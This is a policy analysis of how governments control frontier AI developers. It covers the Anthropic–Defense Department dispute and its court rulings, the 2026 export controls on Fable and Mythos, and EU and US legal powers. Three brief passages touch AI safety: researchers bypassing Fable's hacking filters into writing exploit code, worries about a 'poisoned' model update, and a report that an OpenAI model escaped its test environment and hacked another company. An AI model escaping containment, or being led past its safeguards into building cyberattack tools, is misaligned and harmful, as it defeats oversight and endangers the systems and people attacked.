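The rankings are Belfield's judgements, and he says that experts have reached no consensus. He doesn't weight the seven qualities, so the ranks can't properly be added up. Still, with one point for a first place, two for a second and three for a third, the allied project has the lowest, and so best, total of 10, while the private and national projects tie at 16. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer a national project to private companies. A national project looks safer, more secure and more legitimate, but it is more likely to alarm other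 countries and easier for a government to misuse.

The allied project scores worst on feasibility, and its advantages depend on overcoming that weakness. Belfield argues that allies could contribute things such as Dutch chipmaking equipment, Taiwanese factories and cheap electricity in Canada and Scandinavia. They could also threaten to build a rival project, although he doubts that East Asian countries would risk American military protection to do so. Sharing decisions and secrets would be harder. The worry about secrets goes back to Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. The F-35 itself, whose initial cost Belfield puts at $400 billion, is notorious for delays and overspending.

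Belfield's argument about money has weakened since 2024. He expected frontier training to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030, enough that a company would have to risk its future on it. The four largest spenders now expect to invest over $700 billion in 2026 alone, so companies have shown they can raise such sums without allied governments. The argument would regain strength if lenders became less willing to fund them.

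The nearest existing project is much smaller. In June 2026 the Energy Department and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion research effort under Genesis, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Its first project is to develop laboratories that run on AI and robots.

### The cases for and against state control

Supporters of state control argue that a company building a very powerful system may affect people who have no vote in the matter, while competition and investors push it to release the system quickly. Belfield adds that companies do not bear all the harm an accident causes and are less secure than states. He cites the think tank RAND's five-level scale of protection for model weights. In 2024, no AI company had reached level three, which is enough to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes level four or five, and Belfield doubts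 that companies will go that far unless governments require it and help them.

Opponents of a national AI project worry about what a government would do with the strongest model, including to its own citizens. State programmes can have very little oversight. The leaders of the Manhattan Project kept it secret from most of the Cabinet and Congress. Secrecy also leads to mistakes. During the Cold War, American officials feared a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist, partly because so few people could check the evidence. Other countries might also treat the project as a weapon and respond by racing or threatening force.

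The disagreement is largely about where the danger comes from. Putting one cautious authority in charge would help if the main risk is that companies rush, but a government project could make matters worse if the main risk is rivalry between states. Neither side has a close precedent. The Manhattan Project kept its scientists partly because the United States was at war and no competing employers were offering them millions of dollars.

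The case for stricter rules is stronger than the case for ownership. A government can require secure data centres, outside testing and permission before release without owning the company. Ownership would also give it control over what the researchers build next, but only if they stayed. According to the Cairo Review, the most likely result in the United States resembles the defence industry, with private companies that have security clearances, report to the government and give it priority in a crisis.

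The Cairo Review lists four shocks that might push Washington further: a model with dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, a major training run that regulators discover too late, military dependence on one company's model, and a Chinese breakthrough. Nationalisation would be a poor response to a Chinese breakthrough, because the disruption would slow American research just when the government most wanted it to speed up.

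## Who sets the terms when the military uses a company's model

A military that buys a frontier model has to agree with the supplier on what it may use the model for. In the United States, one such negotiation ended in court in 2026, after the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on two limits on the military use of Claude.

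### How a frontier model reaches a military network

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two main rulings in the dispute, gives the most detailed public account and sets out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gets it through other companies that build it into products and platforms, and cloud providers help test it before it is used. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

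The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret clearance that lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified work. The department and the cloud providers then test each new model separately, giving it realistic prompts and comparing its behaviour with that of other models and people.

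In July 2025 the department's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security customers. The ordinary commercial model, by contrast, refused some prompts in 2025 from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

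Anthropic restricts its commercial models through training, software safeguards and a contract called a usage policy. It trains the models to refuse tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to weigh helpfulness against harm. The safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The usage policy lists uses that customers agree to avoid.

On Claude Gov, the software safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is looser too. By January 2026 it permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

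### What the supplier controls after delivery

Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Developers cannot patch a model like ordinary software. They have to train a replacement, and the department decides when to install it. The two prohibitions therefore existed only as contract terms, and Anthropic would probably never have found out if a military unit had broken them.

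Anthropic has influence before delivery, because what a model learns in training shapes its behavior wherever it runs. The company can also decline to supply the next model, which would hurt a customer over months as the old model fell behind, but would not stop an operation in progress. A developer that sold access through an API would have much more control.

The government's description of the danger changed as these facts came out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the department, declared on 17 March 2026 that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

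The risk of a poisoned update is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a model's weights. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The same is true of models from OpenAI or Google, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining question was whether it could trust Anthropic.

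### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

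Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different kind of reason for each. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models and more testing could in principle resolve that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. That objection depends on a judgement about whether the law is good enough, which testing can't settle. The department's position was that a supplier should not be making that judgement.

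The department argued that it should decide how the military uses a company's model. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. The argument is that commanders need to know in advance that a tool will do what they ask, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

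The clause leaves much of the decision to the department. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and the main American rule on human judgement in the use of force is a department directive, which the department can rewrite.

A meeting on 4 December made matters worse. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at the meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either exclusion. Anthropic had offered exceptions as a concession, but an officer could reasonably take this to mean asking a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

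Then an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael did not cite any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

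On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats seem hard to justify together, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

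The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal steps came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under two laws the next day. Yet on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

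### Two laws and two courts

Both laws let the government keep a risky supplier's technology out of its systems. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one publicly reported use of either before this dispute, in September 2025. They differ in their wording and in which court hears a challenge:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
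| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute lets the department limit what it discloses | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
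| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The United States had by then gone to war with Iran, and the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases in wartime, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

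### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as a hostile supplier hiding malicious code. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term does not make a vendor an adversary.

She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to decide whether less drastic measures would do and explain to Congress why they would not, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available. Department rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who was then negotiating with the company.

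Her most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his memorandum, Michael had attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The contracts had contained the two exclusions for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company its clearance.

The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the clause in private, and pointed out that it had acted only after the refusal. The objection is reasonable, since Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without any such response. Lin's best answer drew on the government's own filings, in which it argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that were true, signing the clause would not have removed the risk.

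The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but she left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to do, and Katsas reasoned that changing what a product will do manipulates its function. FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person" and, on Katsas's reading, requires no bad motive. RedState quotes him accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but finding that its manipulation of Claude was a "certainty", not just a risk.

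Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must also mean something malicious because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. The majority answered that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word does not always imply ill will.

The majority found "ample support" for the department's doubts that Claude would perform when needed, relying on occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it doing what government users asked and on the dispute over the overseas operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

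The best-documented refusal is weak evidence about military use, because it happened at the CDC on the commercial model. The majority's theory also concerns training, but the two sides had been negotiating contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If Anthropic had signed the department's clause, Claude's trained behaviour would have stayed the same. In the government's favour, FASCSA covers risks, so the department did not have to wait for Claude to fail in combat before acting.

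The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains why the two courts could disagree about the designation, and the majority said the rulings could coexist on that basis. It doesn't explain their disagreement over free speech. Both courts looked at the same few days in February, but Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while Katsas saw a buyer reacting to a supplier that refused an essential term.

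Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about urgency. Lin found no emergency that excused acting without notice, partly because the department controls when it installs any new model. The D.C. Circuit found that prompt notice afterwards and a chance to reply were enough. It pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

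### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Her reading has the advantage of limiting what counts as a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's approach would cover a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer that had not paid. FASCSA does require the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted that finding with little scrutiny, so the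 requirement may not restrain a future Secretary much.

The strongest case on the other side is that a wartime buyer must be able to depend on its suppliers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that it is a problem when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, although a contractor's tools can also fail at a bad moment.

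On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Seventeen former national-security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief in support on 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. MeriTalk reports two main arguments:

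- The department announced its conclusion four days before the formal determination and found the reasons afterwards, which the officials called "the hallmark of pretext".
- Developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

The timing is well documented and doesn't depend on guessing at motives. The second argument is a prediction. OpenAI's experience, described below, suggests that a developer that accepts the department's wording can still negotiate some safeguards.

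On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, Law360). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled on the request by early December.

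The FASCSA designation therefore remains in force. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if the department tells them to. It is unclear whether this covers ordinary office tasks. Steptoe notes that the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

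### What other developers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers, that none of them had raised similar concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto. His memorandum has required an "any lawful use" clause in every new AI contract since January, so a developer that signs one has presumably accepted the clause. The full contracts are not public.

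OpenAI announced its agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected two principles close to Anthropic's, prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, and the wording it published based the limits largely on existing law and department policy. After criticism, OpenAI added language against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

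Anthropic wanted its limits to hold even if the law or the department's policy changed, whereas OpenAI's limits on weapons would weaken if the department rewrote its directive.

The agreement also reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memorandum published by the news site The Information. He was criticising a rival on the day it won the work, so his judgement deserves some caution. But if the layer can block requests, it gives OpenAI a technical control that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. It would then also seem to count as manipulation on the D.C. Circuit's reading. The department evidently objected less to a supplier's safeguards when it had agreed to them.

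### What each side could do to the other

Anthropic had little immediate power over the department. It could not switch Claude off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But replacing Claude was slow enough that the department gave itself six months. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

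By 20 November, Michael said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also told CNBC that Anthropic forbids weapons development, but according to RedState's account of the court case, weapons development was among the permitted uses.

The switch seems to have been manageable, and was probably easier in civilian work. One Anthropic partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. But trade associations told Lin's court that contractors were having to re-engineer products that relied on Claude.

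Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, was harder for the government to do without. A supplier has the most influence when it has a capability that competitors lack. In April, while the designations were in dispute, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and Amodei was discussing cooperation with White House officials. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

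The department's own contract mattered little to Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, and its $200 million maximum was less than Meta reportedly offered a single researcher. The measures were a greater threat to Anthropic's business with other companies, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with worries about them. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

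That estimate assumed Anthropic would lose all its business with the federal government and defence contractors. The designation that survived covers only work for the Defense Department, so the loss should be smaller.

The dispute does not seem to have put investors off. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its military agreement. The listing is imperfect evidence that the company could have withstood the original measures, because Lin's injunction had blocked most of them since March.

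The government had more power to harm Anthropic than Anthropic had to harm it, and it had other powers it could use, as the Commerce Department's order in June showed. But the military's leverage over a developer's terms depends largely on having other suppliers. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two exclusions, the military would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel a company to cooperate. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

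Winning a rehearing would restore Anthropic's access to defence contractors' work, but it would not give the company a say in how the military uses AI, because the department could keep buying from developers that accept its clause.

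## Legal powers governments hold over AI companies

As a customer, the Defense Department could stop buying Claude and keep it out of its contractors' work. A government can also give orders to a developer that sells it nothing, if a law allows it. In the United States, most of the laws officials can use are older than frontier AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a review by two law firms, found no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials have to adapt laws written for chips, weapons and wartime factories. The European Union and several American states have written new AI laws.

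In June 2026 the US government intervened in two developers' releases within two weeks. It relied on a statute for the first intervention, though the statute may not have authorized it, and the second was only a request.

### The voluntary review of 2 June

After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, the White House began drafting an order on testing such models before release. An early version gave the government 90 days with each model. Officials invited technology executives to an Oval Office signing, then cancelled the event hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders derailed the order. The most prominent public objection was that the review would slow American developers in their race with China. Lawfare argues that a less publicized worry, that a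 voluntary review could become a licensing system, was legally more important.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that puts the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, in charge of deciding which AI models are dangerous enough to review. The NSA and other agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Section 3(c) of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

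The president gave up little with that disclaimer, because an executive order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have, and Congress has never required a licence to release an AI model.

The law firm Ropes & Gray raised two concerns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). First, because the test is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and the public can't comment on the test as it usually can on federal standards. Second, once most companies take part in a voluntary scheme, those that stay out may face pressure to join. Such pressure emerged less than a month later.

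### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, has filters that block most requests about hacking, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers prompted Fable into identifying software flaws and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. The researchers' report reached the government.

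Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. From then on, the company needed a licence to give either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

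The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian technology with military uses. The department usually works through public rules and lists of controlled items. It can also send an "is informed" letter, privately telling one company that a specific transaction needs a licence. According to a former State Department lawyer in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

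Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The department does not have to hold a hearing or publish its reasons before acting. Courts have limited power to intervene because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

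"Foreign person" covers almost everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check which customers were foreign persons. Customers sign up with an email address, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a cheap VPN (software that disguises a user's location) defeats location checks.

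The order was also poorly suited to the danger it addressed. Anthropic could still serve Americans, including criminals, and the bypass worked just as well for them. An American customer could also have passed the model's answers to anyone abroad.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on customers' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. That could make the next order easier to issue, because a developer that can tell foreigners from Americans does not have to cut off its American customers. The burden would then fall almost entirely on people who cannot vote in American elections.

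On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

### The security case

Officials gave little public explanation. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities was to blame and had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the government said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and build a cyber weapon.

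The worry was reasonable on its face. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model with filters added, so a serious failure of those filters would have made that ability available to hundreds of millions of users.

To support its claim that the bypass was minor, Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that demonstrated the exploit. If so, a Chinese company was already offering whatever the order kept from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but anyone with access to the models and the report could repeat them. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce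 Department's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials could not have known all this on the Friday evening, and a short pause while they checked would have been easier to defend. But the order had no end date and stayed in force for 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

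### Is using a model an export?

Customers only used Fable remotely, so nobody had sent its weights abroad. To license remote use, the Commerce Department had to treat it as an export of the model.

Export law recognises exports that never cross a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". A deemed export occurs only if the technology is "released", and the dispute is largely about what that word means.

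Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with Fable does not release technology, because the user never sees the weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release, but Anthropic had not done so.

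The Commerce Department's past practice also suggests that its export controls don't cover remote use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The opinions are still on the department's website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, though, because legislatures sometimes pass laws merely to remove doubt.

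The best argument for the department's position is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability from its answers, then giving access to the model begins to look like transferring it. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the version a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can use it to reconstruct source code, the version people write. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distilling a model may be far easier than reconstructing a large program. Even so, distillation would justify a limit on mass querying more readily than a ban on every foreign user.

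Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the argument about "release", because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named two models, not particular answers or items.

The order's scope is harder to defend than its legal theory. The military-intelligence provision applies to a list of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against all foreigners, though the firm accepts that the models' hacking ability gives the concern behind the order some basis.

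Emergency sanctions law might have been an alternative. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the law exempts "informational materials", and Fable's answers arguably qualify.

The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. It sued on 23 June. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The department lifted the controls a week later, and as far as public reports show, no court has ruled on the theory.

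The department has since gone further with a November rule on overseas data centres, in which it claims the authority to license the sale of computing power located abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told an interviewer that the department's own lawyers had once concluded it lacked this authority, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

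### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it announced a limited preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that officials had asked for this and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*, which relays The Information's report of the memo, names Lutnick among the officials involved in the discussions. Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Altman thought extensive safety testing was fine, but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of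 the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, Axios reported. The delay lasted only 12 days, but the government had more say over this release than over Fable's. It helped decide who could use the model at all, whereas with Fable it had excluded foreigners from a product already on sale. Because OpenAI agreed, there was no formal order for a court to review.

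The administration finished the framework for future reviews in early August. According to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which in practice means those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. American open-weight models are exempt, which is odd for security because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because the administration wants American alternatives to cheap Chinese open models.

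The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer may still share a model with a foreign government for testing.

### Licensing without rules

Critics on the left and the right have described the system in similar terms, as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, does so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On the right, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours new technology, called it "de facto involuntary licensing" on the day OpenAI announced its preview. The writer's main complaint, in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

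This makes the system less useful than ordinary licensing even for the companies that get through it. A drug company knows roughly which trials the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects, and approval gives it some assurance. A White House economic adviser earlier called for an "FDA for AI", but the administration backed away from the idea. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control by opponents of that proposal, compares the Fable order to the FDA telling everyone one day to stop drinking milk without explaining why.

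Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access before an election, or holding back a model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration that issued the June order had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February, so people suspected the order was retaliation. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later and the fairly quick settlement weaken that suspicion but don't remove it, because the administration talked with OpenAI but gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

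R Street warns that foreign customers now know Washington can cut them off without notice, which gives them a reason to build or buy alternatives.

The government has good reason to classify a test of hacking ability, because a published test would help attackers and let developers train for it. It may also need to act within hours, which notice and comment does not allow. But neither reason justifies keeping the procedure itself secret or denying companies an appeal afterward. The Center for American Progress and Anthropic both accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they want Congress to specify in law when it can.

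Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Any such law would have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into a licensing system without waiting for them to decide.

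### Emergency production powers

Unlike an export order, the Defense Production Act compels a company to supply something. Before an agency can put its order ahead of a company's other work, the president must find that the contract is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Refusing a valid order without good reason is a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

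The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier reject an order for a product it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Both exceptions would have mattered if Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had carried out his February threat to use the act on Anthropic. He never did, so no court had to decide whether they applied. The military already had Claude Gov, so the government could have argued that it was ordering an existing product. Anthropic could have answered that its ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was one of its regular terms. The government's case would have been weaker if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude, since a model without its trained refusals is arguably a new product.

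A president who went beyond the act would be taking a legal risk. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because no statute authorised the seizure. That ruling is the main legal obstacle to a president taking over an AI company by decree.

### Fines and market bans

The European Union's powers come from its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. All developers that sell such models in Europe must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any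 model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used, so every frontier model qualifies.

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company and run its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require changes, restrict sales in the EU or have the model withdrawn. It normally lets the company respond before deciding, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August.

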